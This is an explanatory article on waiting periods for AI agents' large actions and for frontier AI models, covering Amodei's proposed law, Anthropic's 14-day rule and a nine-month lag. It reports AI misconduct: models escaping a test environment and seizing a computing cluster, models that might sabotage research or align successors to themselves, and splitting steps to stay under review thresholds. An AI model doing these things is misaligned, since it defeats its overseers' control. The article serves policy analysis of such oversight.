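# Mandatory waiting periods for major AI decisions, and how splitting a decision into small steps can evade them

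## What a mandatory waiting period is and how splitting defeats it

A mandatory waiting period, also called a cooling-off period, is a rule that a large step may not take effect until a fixed time has passed, so that people can examine it and, in most versions, stop it. Governments have long imposed such periods on doorstep sales, company mergers and mass dismissals. In 2026 the idea was extended to large transfers of money or computing power by AI systems, and to the use of AI models more capable than their predecessors.

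Suppose a manufacturer lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines agents as systems that can independently take actions to pursue complex goals with limited human oversight. One night the agent reads an invoice, matches it to an order and prepares a payment of two million dollars to an account the firm has never paid before. The invoice may be genuine. Without a waiting period, the money leaves within seconds and the finance director finds out in the morning. A hold, which is a waiting period for a single transaction or action, would keep the payment pending for a day. The finance director would get a message and could cancel the payment.

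When an AI company finishes training a model better than any it has built before, its researchers could immediately use it to write code and run experiments for the next model. A mandatory waiting period would delay that use for some weeks while people test the new model. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has adopted a 14-day wait of this sort, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends one of 60 to 90 days.

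### What counts as a new model

The company's case is more complicated than it looks because a new AI model develops gradually. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it operates, over weeks or months, and engineers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. (NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* uses "checkpoint" differently, to mean a gate at which a model needs evidence of safety before it may advance.) A late checkpoint is usually somewhat better than an early one, and the company chooses which to use. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability anyone has reached so far.

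The afternoon's work in the example is internal deployment, which means a company's use of its own model before or without releasing it to the public. A rule about public releases would not cover this. Amodei's proposed law would therefore require a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use one internally, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the law would let regulators block either.

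The concern with internal use stems from recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors, which then do the same. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* defines this as happening without human intervention, a condition that matters because AI already helps with the work. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, divides the development into three stages. In the first, humans design the experiments and write the code with AI's help. In the second, AI does most of this while humans supervise. In the third, AI designs, trains and tests its successor without human involvement. He places the industry in the second stage.

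*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement. According to The Straits Times, Amodei concedes that models cannot yet build their successors alone but thinks they may be able to soon. Partial self-improvement already has measurable effects. The same article cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

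### The parts of the rule

Consumer law's cooling-off period for doorstep sales has every part that a waiting period needs. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, issued its Cooling-Off Rule on 26 October 1972 (FTC, 1995). The trigger is the event or measurement that makes the period apply. Here it is a sale that the seller solicits in person away from the seller's place of business, such as in the buyer's home, a workplace, a dormitory lounge, a hotel room, a fairground or a restaurant (FTC, 2015). The threshold is the size a step must reach before the trigger counts. It was originally $25, and in 2015 the FTC raised it to $130 for sales outside the buyer's home.

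In a doorstep sale, the clock runs for three business days from the transaction. The buyer is the reviewer and also has the power to stop the sale. She can cancel on her own, and the seller must tell her so both aloud and in writing. The last part is the default at expiry, which determines what happens if the reviewer has not decided when time runs out. In this case, the sale stands.

The European Union's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 has the same parts but different terms. It gives buyers fourteen days to withdraw from online and telephone sales as well as doorstep ones. For goods, the period starts on delivery, so that buyers can look at what they bought before deciding.

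The parts carry over to AI, though some of them become much harder to fill in:

| Part | US doorstep sale | Hold on an agent's payment (invented example) | Amodei's proposed wait for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A sale in person, away from the seller's premises | The agent orders a transfer | A company wants to use a new frontier model to advance later ones |
| Threshold | 25 dollars at home, 130 elsewhere | 100,000 dollars | The model is significantly more capable |
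| Clock | Three business days | One day | 60 to 90 days at first |
| Reviewer | The buyer | The firm's finance director | A qualified agency |
| Power to stop | The buyer cancels | She cancels | The agency extends the wait; regulators can block internal use |
| Default at expiry | The sale stands | The payment goes out | Use begins, unless the agency has extended the wait |

Checking a dollar threshold only requires reading the contract, but checking whether a model is "significantly more capable" requires a test, a score and a model to compare it with, and reasonable people will disagree about all three. The default is listed last but deserves more attention than that suggests. If the agency has too few staff to finish in time, the shortage leads to an approval when the default is to go ahead and a ban when the default is to stay blocked.

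A rule can also leave out the reviewer, as a voluntary wait easily does. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, criticizes Anthropic's wait on this point, because the company exempts safety work and alone decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capabilities work.

### Three purposes of waiting

The doorstep rule exists so that a decision-maker can reconsider. The FTC's advice to consumers begins with high-pressure sales tactics and buyers who wish they had slowed down. *The FTC's Door-to-Door Sales Rule*, a 1975 law-journal article, describes the rule as a chance for consumers to change their minds. Nobody else examines the sale to check, for example, whether a new roof was worth the price.

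Merger notification has a different purpose, which is to give an outsider time to review the decision. Two large firms that want to merge must tell a competition authority and wait while it examines the deal, even if they are already sure they want to go ahead.

A notice period instead gives the people who will bear the consequences time to prepare or leave. An employee who learns in March that the plant will close in May can look for another job. The notice helps her even though, in most cases, she cannot stop the closure and nobody reviews it.

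A rule-maker who confuses these purposes will copy the wrong parts. A right to reconsider helps a buyer under pressure because the pressure ends when the salesman leaves. A company racing its competitors is under the same pressure on day fourteen as on day one, so a wait that relies on the company to reconsider probably changes little. A notice period that gives no one the power to stop the decision only postpones the danger from a dangerous model.

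Amodei's proposal relies mainly on preparation and on outside review by the agency that can extend the wait. Preparation is the theme of his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argues for slowing the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Here, the people preparing are mostly security staff, evaluators and alignment researchers, who work on whether a model's behaviour fits human values. The public could prepare only if the company had to announce an internal model, as an ordinary notice period would require.

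One aim of the proposal is to slow the loop in which each model helps develop the next, which fits none of the three purposes and is not a reason for waiting periods in doorstep sales or mergers. A wait between finishing a model and using it on the next one adds a delay to every cycle, whether or not anybody reviews anything in the meantime. According to The Straits Times, Amodei thinks even a limited delay is enough to prevent a new model from starting at once on the next generation, which is why he speaks of a speed limit.

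The doorstep rule gives a person time to reconsider their own decision. A hold on an agent's payment is similar, but it gives the finance director in the example her first chance to consider a decision the agent made. In substance, the hold is outside review, even though she works in the same organization.

### Why delay appeals for AI

Speed is the most obvious reason. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence, sorting messages, drafting replies and declining requests at dozens of items an hour. If the leader approves each item, she is making every decision herself again and loses the time she hoped to save. If she reviews only the overall pattern, she may not recognise a harm until it has already happened. Constant monitoring doesn't solve the problem either, because Baum and colleagues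 note that it is the part of supervision people find hardest to keep up, as attention drifts and anomalies become familiar.

A hold on large steps is a compromise between these. The agent handles small matters alone, and a person reviews the few that are large enough to cause harm. Baum and colleagues propose that the person in charge write down the agent's rules and values beforehand, along with escalation conditions, the circumstances in which it must hand over to a human. A hold with a threshold is about the simplest escalation condition.

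The other reason is that some acts cannot be undone, so the wait has to come before they take effect. The doorstep rule can let a sale go through and reverse it afterwards because the buyer can return the vacuum cleaner. But a payment may never be recovered once a fraudster has moved it through three more accounts, and nobody can recall a model's weights once thieves have copied them. If a model with a hidden flaw has helped to build its successor, the company must either trust the successor or throw away expensive work.

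A regulator can also enforce a waiting period without understanding the decision being delayed, an advantage that advocates mention less often. Judging whether a new model is safe takes tests, and NDTV Profit reports Amodei's concern that powerful models may evade them. Checking that sixty days have passed is easier, though it doesn't ensure that people use the time well. The weakness is that somebody must first decide which steps are large enough to require a wait.

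### How splitting works

Splitting means carrying out one large change as several steps that each stay below the threshold for a waiting period. Suppose a rule delays any transfer of 100 or more. An agent would have to wait to send 120 in one payment, but it can send two payments of 60 without delay. The recipient still ends up with 120, and no person has had a chance to review the transfer.

A total of any size *S* can get past a threshold *T* if it is split into *n* equal parts, where *n* is greater than *S*/*T*. For example, 10,000 can be moved past a threshold of 100 in 101 payments of about 99 each. AI's speed makes delay attractive, but it also makes this kind of evasion easy. A customer at a bank counter would need much of the week to make the payments, and the cashier would remember him. Software can make them in a short loop that can finish before anyone reads the first notification.

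In law, deliberately splitting cash transactions to avoid a reporting duty is called structuring. Decisions can also be split with no intent to evade a rule, and this may turn out to be common with AI agents. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine for a month. Claude repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts when employees prompted it, and the machine lost money. A later version at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal* lost over 1,000 dollars. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge that these sums are trivial, but Claude sold the cubes in small transactions, so a hold on large transactions would not have delayed any of the sales. Baum and colleagues describe the general pattern as streams of "micro-actions" that have low individual stakes but whose total consequences can be severe.

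Capability can be split in the same way as money. Suppose a company scores its models on a test, and a wait applies to any model that scores at least 10 points higher than the one in use. The company deploys a checkpoint that is 6 points better, then a few weeks later replaces it with another that is 6 points better again. It has gained 12 points without triggering the wait. This can happen without any intent to evade the rule, because training produces checkpoints in small increments anyway and gradual upgrades are ordinary engineering. Models also differ from money in that the first checkpoint can help build the second.

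Parekh summarises Amodei's speed limit as a wait before companies may use a "significantly more capable" frontier model to improve the next one. The effect of this rule depends on which earlier model the new one is compared with. Gardhouse and colleagues find a related weakness in the European Union's AI Act, which in their reading tacitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries at deployment and that its risks stay relatively stable afterwards. Neither assumption holds for a model that improves in small steps.

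Lowering the threshold is a poor fix. At a threshold of 50, the two payments of 60 would both wait, but so would many harmless payments between 50 and 100, and the agent could switch to payments of 40. Lowering the threshold each time the agent does this would eventually make every payment wait, which is the same problem as having the research leader approve every email.

The better fix is an aggregation rule, which counts several small steps as one when applying the threshold. The FTC's doorstep rule has one, since its threshold applies to the purchase price whether the seller writes one contract or several. For payments, the usual method is to add up the steps within a rolling window, a period of fixed length that ends at the present moment. With a 24-hour window, the second payment of 60 brings the total to 120 and has to wait, but an agent that leaves 25 hours between the two payments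 still avoids the wait. For models, a rule-maker can measure from the last-cleared baseline, which is the last state that completed a wait or review, however long ago that was. The second checkpoint is then 12 points above the baseline, and the company has to wait before using it.

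## Waiting periods proposed and adopted for new AI models

In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a waiting period required by law and announced a shorter one at Anthropic. Two earlier schemes from the same year also dealt with the time between finishing an AI model and using it. In June, Executive Order 14409 set up voluntary US government access to new models for up to 30 days before their release. In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed that AI research should use only models that finished training about nine months earlier.

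| | Amodei's proposed law | Anthropic's own wait | AI Futures Project's lag | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A significantly more capable frontier model | A new model that "advances the frontier" | Any model, whatever its capability | A planned release |
| What it blocks | Use in improving later frontier models | Use in research on the capabilities of later models | Use in any AI research and development | Nothing; the government gets early access |
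| Length | 60 to 90 days at first | 14 days | About nine months | Up to 30 days |
| Who decides | An agency, which can extend the wait | Anthropic | Auditors judge what counts as AI research | The company chooses whether to take part |
| Binding | Yes, if Congress passes it | No | Yes, if a government adopts it | No |

### The proposed legal wait

The waiting period is the fourth of Amodei's five principles and the only one that depends on elapsed time rather than on what someone learns about a model. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile but detailed opinion piece, government agencies or organisations they license would test models for dangers in biology and cybersecurity and for loss of control. They would also test how well a company protects its model weights and secret algorithms. Evaluators with roughly an employee's access would work inside every frontier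 company, much as supervisors do at banks.

The regulators could block a model's release as well as its training and internal use, and they would have to follow a defined administrative process. Separately, a qualified agency would set capability thresholds with safety and security requirements attached. It could block a model that passed a threshold without meeting those requirements, and would not have to show that the model presented an imminent danger. Amodei names CAISSI, the AI safety body at the US standards institute NIST, as one agency that could do this. The law could instead cap the computing power that companies devote to capabilities, but he prefers blocking, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

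So the agency could still stop a model after its 60-day wait. The wait matters because these other powers are slow to use. Tests take weeks, and an administrative process can take longer. Without a wait, a flawed model could help build its successor during that time.

Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. In a chain reaction, each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others, and operators push in rods that absorb neutrons to keep the reaction from running away. Just as operators can push a rod in further, the agency could lengthen the wait substantially if the cycle sped up.

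The wait would probably have narrow exceptions for alignment, security and other safety work. Selling the model is different from using it to enhance later frontier models, so a company could presumably offer it to customers during the wait if the model had passed the required tests. A competitor could then buy access on the first day of sales and use the model for its own AI research while the company that built it was still waiting. To prevent this, a well-drafted law would have to bind anyone who uses the model for that purpose, including customers.

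A waiting-period law would also have to define which companies are at the frontier. The usual measure is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOPs. Hot Air published a complaint that sample legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress sets the threshold at 10^25, although today's leading models take about 10^27. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26. Amodei maintains that the regulation he supports falls entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies. With a threshold of 10^25, however, a company could train a model with a hundredth of the leaders' computing power and still come under the law. Whether that company would have to wait for an ordinary upgrade depends on whether "significantly more capable" means better than its own last model or better than the best in the industry.

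Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum and would leave states free to go further in most areas, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). This suggests that a state could require a longer wait than Congress does. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes him as saying that companies should remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Under that rule, a company that waited its 60 days but skipped the testing could still be sued and have to pay for the harm.

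### Anthropic's own 14 days

Anthropic's waiting period starts when a model that "advances the frontier" finishes training. For the next 14 days, the company will not use that model in research to improve the capabilities of future models, though it may use it for safety, alignment and security work. Lotz reports that Amodei calls the period experimental and a small first step towards the legal speed limit he wants. Anthropic may lengthen the waiting period over time.

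Fourteen days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei recommends for everyone. Global News attributes the difference to pressure from investors and rivals, which is plausible given that Amodei writes that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waited 90 days alone could lose most of a lead that size, whereas a law would impose the same wait on its American competitors and leave their order roughly unchanged. A company can therefore consistently want a longer wait for all than it is willing to adopt alone. But because the voluntary wait is so much shorter, it is weak evidence of how a 60-day wait would work in practice.

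According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan page that collects reactions to Amodei's September essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The two launches were about seven weeks apart, which is long enough for a 14-day wait but too short for a 60-day one. This comparison is rough because release dates only approximate when training ends, and Opus 5.5 may not have counted as advancing the frontier.

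Anthropic decides which work counts as safety and which as capabilities, an arrangement that Tech Trenches criticises. It also decides whether a model advances the frontier and when its training has ended. Even a neutral party would find it difficult to separate safety work from capabilities work. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two, and doubts that a regulator, who knows much less than the company, could separate them. For example, a better method for spotting a model's mistakes also helps to train a model that makes fewer of them. Anthropic has meanwhile moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities teams to alignment and security, and more than 100 others are to follow. There may be good safety reasons for the move, but it also increases the amount of work that the exemption covers.

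Outsiders could check some of this. Global News reports that in October the company agreed to let METR independently assess its models and safety practices. Evaluators inside a company are best placed to see what a new model does in its first two weeks, but their view may be limited. According to thezvi, AI companies have let evaluators in but have not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect intellectual property. Evaluators who cannot see the company's research projects cannot tell whether any of them used the new model during that period.

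News reports often mention the 14-day wait together with a longer, unrelated delay. Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, when it learns its basic abilities from a large body of data. Lotz reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

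The postponement delays the start of one particular training run, while the 14-day wait applies to each qualifying model after its training. During the postponement, existing models remain available for research and, as UA.News notes, smaller-scale internal research continues and makes up for some of the lost time. The postponement has no fixed end date and lasts until Anthropic is satisfied with its own security and alignment. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing had already disclosed in late October that the company had put off pretraining by more than a month.

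### A nine-month lag for AI research

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has tentatively proposed that people may use AI models to help with AI research and development only if those models were trained at least nine months earlier. The group spent "the better part of a week" on this and other proposals, which responded to an open letter from more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

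Under the nine-month rule, researchers could use a model for capabilities work only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 January 2027. Its researchers could use the model for this work from 15 January under Anthropic's voluntary rule, from 2 March under a 60-day law, and from about 1 October under the nine-month rule.

The age limit also applies to every model, so nobody has to show that a model is "significantly more capable" than an earlier one. As an alternative, the group mentions a cap on a research model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, but considers this more complicated. An age limit needs only a reliable date for the end of training.

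How far behind the frontier the permitted models would be depends on the speed of progress. As an illustration, suppose that some measure of capability doubles every *D* days and improves steadily. A model that is *L* days old is then behind the newest one by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*):

| Minimum age of models used in research | Capability doubles every 360 days | Capability doubles every 90 days |
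|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.03 | 1.11 |
| 60 days | 1.12 | 1.59 |
| 90 days | 1.19 | 2.00 |
| 270 days | 1.68 | 8.00 |

Actual models arrive in jumps, so the gap at any moment could be smaller or larger than this. The AI Futures Project sees it as an advantage that its rule has larger effects when progress is fast and therefore more dangerous, as in the table. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement will speed up progress much might also accept the rule, since they would expect it to have little effect. The table shows that a 14-day wait would leave researchers with models only about a tenth behind, even if capability doubled every three months.

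The group gives two further reasons for a lag. First, a sufficiently capable model with aims of its own could sabotage research and shape its successor to share those aims, and a lag delays the use of such a model in AI research. Second, companies would probably sell their models before their own researchers could use them for AI work. In the example above, customers might get the model in March, seven months before the company could use it to develop a successor. The AI Futures Project calls this a "negative internal-public gap" and expects it to help society respond, because the public would see what a model can do before it contributes to the next one.

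Enforcing the rule is harder than checking a date, because auditors would have to look at what a newer model was doing and decide whether it counted as helping with AI research. The group thinks this is feasible with some practice. It would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

Instead of a lag, the AI Futures Project would prefer that outside assessors estimate the risk at each company and the government set a maximum, provided that the assessors are competent. If a company caught a model trying to align its successor to itself, the right response would be to withdraw the model until the company had a remedy. A lag only keeps newer models out of research, so the misbehaving model would be allowed in once it was old enough, unless another rule prevented that. However, the group worries that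 risk estimates are subjective, so companies could lobby over them and a hostile government could use them to punish a company it dislikes, whereas a lag treats every company alike.

### Delaying release and delaying internal use

Executive Order 14409 concerns a later moment, the release of a model to the public. It invites companies to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days beforehand. A leaked draft had 90 days, and companies reportedly wanted 14. Unlike a waiting period, the order sets no minimum, so a company that gave reviewers access for only a week would still comply. Participation is voluntary, and the order provides the reviewer that the doorstep rule calls for but not the power to stop a release. The framework has not been published, so outsiders cannot tell which models it covers, what the reviewers look for, or what would happen if they found something alarming.

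Even a strict, compulsory version would not have slowed AI research. If the law delayed the release of the model finished on 1 January by 30 days, customers would get it on 31 January, but the company's researchers could still use it from 1 January to write code and run experiments for the next model. Work on the successor would therefore begin on the same day as it would without the law. A 90-day delay would make customers wait longer but would not change when researchers could start. Only a rule on internal deployment would cover the use of one model to build the next.

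The limited evidence suggests that this period matters. In November, METR estimated that perhaps 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's model development came from AI doing AI research, Freedom Bunker reports. That work happens inside the company whether or not the model is on sale. The estimate is uncertain because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

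Delaying a model's release can indirectly slow or speed up research. While a company cannot sell its newest model, it earns less and collects no records of how customers use the model, which it might have used for training. But serving customers takes a great deal of computing power. The AI Futures Project has separately proposed making companies reserve a minimum share of their computing power for customers so that less remains for capabilities research. By the same logic, a company that has to hold back a popular model might have more computing power left for building the next one.

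Release delays have a separate purpose, which is to keep dangerous abilities from outsiders who would misuse them. Companies imposed several in 2026, none with a fixed length. In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The restriction did not fully work, since according to Freedom Bunker, a group on the chat service Discord got into the model on its first day. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. More recently, it paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse.

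A long delay before release can widen the gap between what a company has and what the public knows about. Freedom Bunker, a partisan page, cites anonymous people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, who claim that both companies are withholding models far more capable than any they have released because they are too dangerous to make public. If this is true, a rule that only delays release would still let the companies use these models to develop better ones.

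Anthropic has also delayed internal use at least once outside its new 14-day rule, when it pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to Global News. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) mentions that a wait could also block the training of later checkpoints. Amodei's version does not restrict training, and research can continue with the older models. This is one reason Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate only a modest effect on the arrival of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities.

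### Replies to the proposal

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The plan has no waiting period. UA.News describes a series of capability levels, where a company must prove it has protected itself against the risks of the next level before moving up. The first test is whether people can see and understand what the model is doing.

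This resembles the capability thresholds in Amodei's fifth principle more than his wait. A company could move up as soon as it had convincing safeguards, which might be immediately or after years. The main weakness of a fixed wait is that it can end before anyone has learned whether the model is safe. A condition of this kind avoids that problem, but somebody must judge the proof. Amodei gives that job to an agency with the power to block. According to UA.News, OpenAI does not explain what role the government would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

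Any rule triggered by a model's capability needs a way to measure that capability. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of a text. The company considers it the closest equivalent to an IQ for models and promises to publish its results regularly. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. A company could use it to track its own models, but a law that applied one threshold to all companies would first have to prescribe the calculation.

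Representative Greg Casar answered Amodei by pointing to a bill he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed. The bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei still rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

A bill closer to Amodei's own views has had a difficult start. A draft that Anthropic was promoting in Congress leaked in October, and UA.News reports that a leading Anthropic lobbyist then promised to revise it, including on whether federal rules would override state law. A month later, Amodei said federal law should be a minimum. Prospects for legislation may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers, as their leaders have joined the calls for an AI bill. But President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation,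 and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) says the White House's response could be chilly.

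## What a delay buys and what it costs

A waiting period for AI models can give people time to examine a particular model before researchers rely on it. It can also slow AI progress overall, which leaves more time for safety research, legislation and defences against misuse. A delay can provide much of one benefit but hardly any of the other. Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run gave the company at least six more weeks to work on security. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more, because the rest of the company's research continues.

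### How much a wait slows progress

A waiting period postpones the help that each new model gives to AI research, so how much it slows progress depends on how much new models help. The most direct estimate comes from METR, which said in November 2026 that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. According to thezvi, METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. AI's contribution is therefore about 0.8 times the historical rate, or roughly 0.2 to 1.6 times if the 80% share holds across METR's range.

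Other measurements are less clear. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, points out that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August, although Anthropic's own benchmarks put its Mythos models on a steeper trend. METR's figure also covers only one company.

A waiting period postpones only part of AI's contribution, since researchers can keep using the previous model. Take a company that needs 240 days to build model B with the help of model A. Each new model doubles the speed of research, and each successor takes the same amount of work. The table shows the day on which the company finishes each model, with and without a 60-day wait before researchers may use it:

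| Model | No wait | 60-day wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Day 240 | Day 240 | 0 days |
| C | Day 360 | Day 390 | 30 days |
| D | Day 420 | Day 480 | 60 days |
| E | Day 450 | Day 540 | 90 days |

The researchers finish model B on time because they built it with a model they already had. They then spend 60 days working at A's speed, doing work that would have taken 30 days with B, so C arrives 30 days late. They lose another 30 days on D and another 30 on E. The total delay is 90 days, which is longer than one 60-day wait but only half as long as three, because research continues during each wait.

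A wait of *L* days delays the company by *L* × (1 − 1/*r*) days per cycle, where *r* is the speed of research with the new model divided by its speed with the old one. This holds as long as the wait ends before the next model is finished. If a new model makes research only 10% faster, a 60-day wait delays the company by about five and a half days per cycle.

Gould and Bostock used a much more detailed simulation, the AI Futures Project's latest model of takeoff. Takeoff is the period in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development. In their results, published on 2 December 2026, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. They too say the effect is modest because research continues with the best model already deployed, which is only slightly behind.

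Each day of the 14-day wait produces about 2.6 days of delay, compared with 2.1 for the 60-day wait. The example of the invented company suggests one reason why longer waits produce less delay per day. With a 270-day wait, the company would finish model C before its researchers could use model B, so the last 30 days of B's wait would not delay C. Model E would arrive 285 days late, barely more than one day of delay for each day of waiting.

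Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, has published the group's own estimates for two earlier milestones. The first is an AI that matches the best human researchers and so fully automates AI research. The second is an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Wait | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
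| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months later, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 126 days later |

The two sets of estimates agree well, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, and he calls one of the assumptions generous. He assumes the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. Congress would have to act within weeks to meet that date, and a rule that covered only "significantly more capable" models would let small upgrades through immediately.

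How fast AI would progress without a wait matters even more. After METR's report, Lifland moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, and his colleagues also expect one in 2027. The chance of that is somewhat under 50%, according to thezvi. IFP thinks even full automation of AI research might only keep capabilities growing at today's rate, for instance because companies run short of data. In that case, each new model would add little to the speed of research, and a wait would postpone little progress.

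The value of the extra time also depends on when it comes. Lifland's medians suggest that a wait of 60 to 90 days would add about two months before AI research is fully automated and another month and a half to three months after that, although subtracting medians gives only an approximation. The AI Futures Project considers time late in takeoff the most valuable, because the danger is greater then and the AIs are capable enough to help with alignment. A lag on the models used puts more of the delay in that later period than a fixed limit on computing power for research does.

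### What reviewers can learn before the wait ends

Even if waits delay superintelligence by four months, reviewers have only 60 days with each model, or 14 under Anthropic's current rule, before researchers start using it.

Fourteen days is probably enough for automated tests of dangerous abilities and for people to try to provoke bad behaviour. Evaluators can run many of these tests at once if they have the computers. But they cannot speed up a test of how an agent behaves over a three-week project, so they could not finish it in 14 days. In 30 days they could run it once. In 90 days they could run it four times in a row, which would give them time to find a fault, try a fix and check whether it worked.

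Slow tests will probably matter more as models improve. annawang would start with a wait of perhaps 10 days and possibly raise it to 90, because more capable models begin to show problems that are hard to bring out quickly. She mentions swarms (groups of agents working together), long tasks and memory. An agent with a memory might behave well in its first week and badly after it has collected a month of notes. IFP reports that in July, multiple copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to escape a closed test environment, take over one of the company's computing clusters and attack outside services. A test of a single copy could easily have missed this.

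Amodei says Anthropic's pretraining delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Global News. This is the company's own count, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many Anthropic would have fixed anyway. Spread over six weeks, that is more than 400 a day, so software probably found most of them and many were probably minor.

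The comparison with a waiting period is also imperfect. Anthropic postponed a training run and moved people to security, whereas a wait on using a new model lets capabilities researchers keep working with the old one. The 18,000 issues were in the company's systems, so finding them did not require examining a new model. Fixing them may well make the next model's weights harder to steal, but it provides no information about how that model will behave.

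A government reviewer might not finish on time. According to Sylvester (2024), US federal agencies missed over 1,400 of the deadlines Congress set them between 1995 and 2014, more than half of the total. Many such deadlines are for much larger tasks than testing one model, so agencies could miss 60-day review deadlines less often. Still, an agency that tests models for several companies at once would need staff and computers before the first review period began. IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the AI body at NIST.

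### Evidence from handgun and consumer waits

Nobody has measured the effect of a waiting period on AI, but researchers have studied waits in other areas. In *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths* (2017), Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin studied US state laws that make buyers wait, usually for a few days, before taking a handgun home. For every change in these laws since 1970, they compared gun deaths in states that introduced or dropped a wait with deaths in other states over the same years. Waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17%. They also seemed to reduce gun suicides by 7 to 11%, though this result depended more on which other factors the researchers controlled for.

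States that adopt waiting periods may differ from the rest in other ways, so the researchers also studied a federal law that imposed waits on states that had not chosen them. From 1994 to 1998, the Brady Act required a wait of up to five days in states that had no comparable law. Gun homicides fell there too, relative to states the Act did not affect. The researchers estimate that existing waits prevented around 750 gun homicides a year and that extending them to every state would prevent about 910 more.

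These results show that a short delay can prevent harm, not just postpone it, probably because angry or desperate buyers calm down. A company's wish to use its best model doesn't fade in the same way, so there is no reason to expect a waiting period for AI to reduce harm by 17%. A waiting period also can't stop buyers from using a gun they already own, and an AI company always has a previous model to use during the wait. The effect of an AI waiting period would be harder to measure. Researchers studying gun waiting periods could compare dozens of states over more than four decades, but only a few companies build frontier models, and the most serious outcomes may happen only once.

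Consumer cooling-off periods have a poorer record. In *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014), the law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed businesses that must tell customers they can cancel and found that customers rarely do so. Some may be happy with what they bought, and the right to cancel may discourage the worst sales tactics. But Sovern calls the protection illusory because the rules rely largely on a written notice that buyers may ignore.

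The finding is another reason not to rely on an AI company to reverse its own decision. Independent evaluators, by contrast, have the job of examining the model and lose nothing by finding fault with it, so low cancellation rates for vacuum cleaners are poor evidence of how often they would object.

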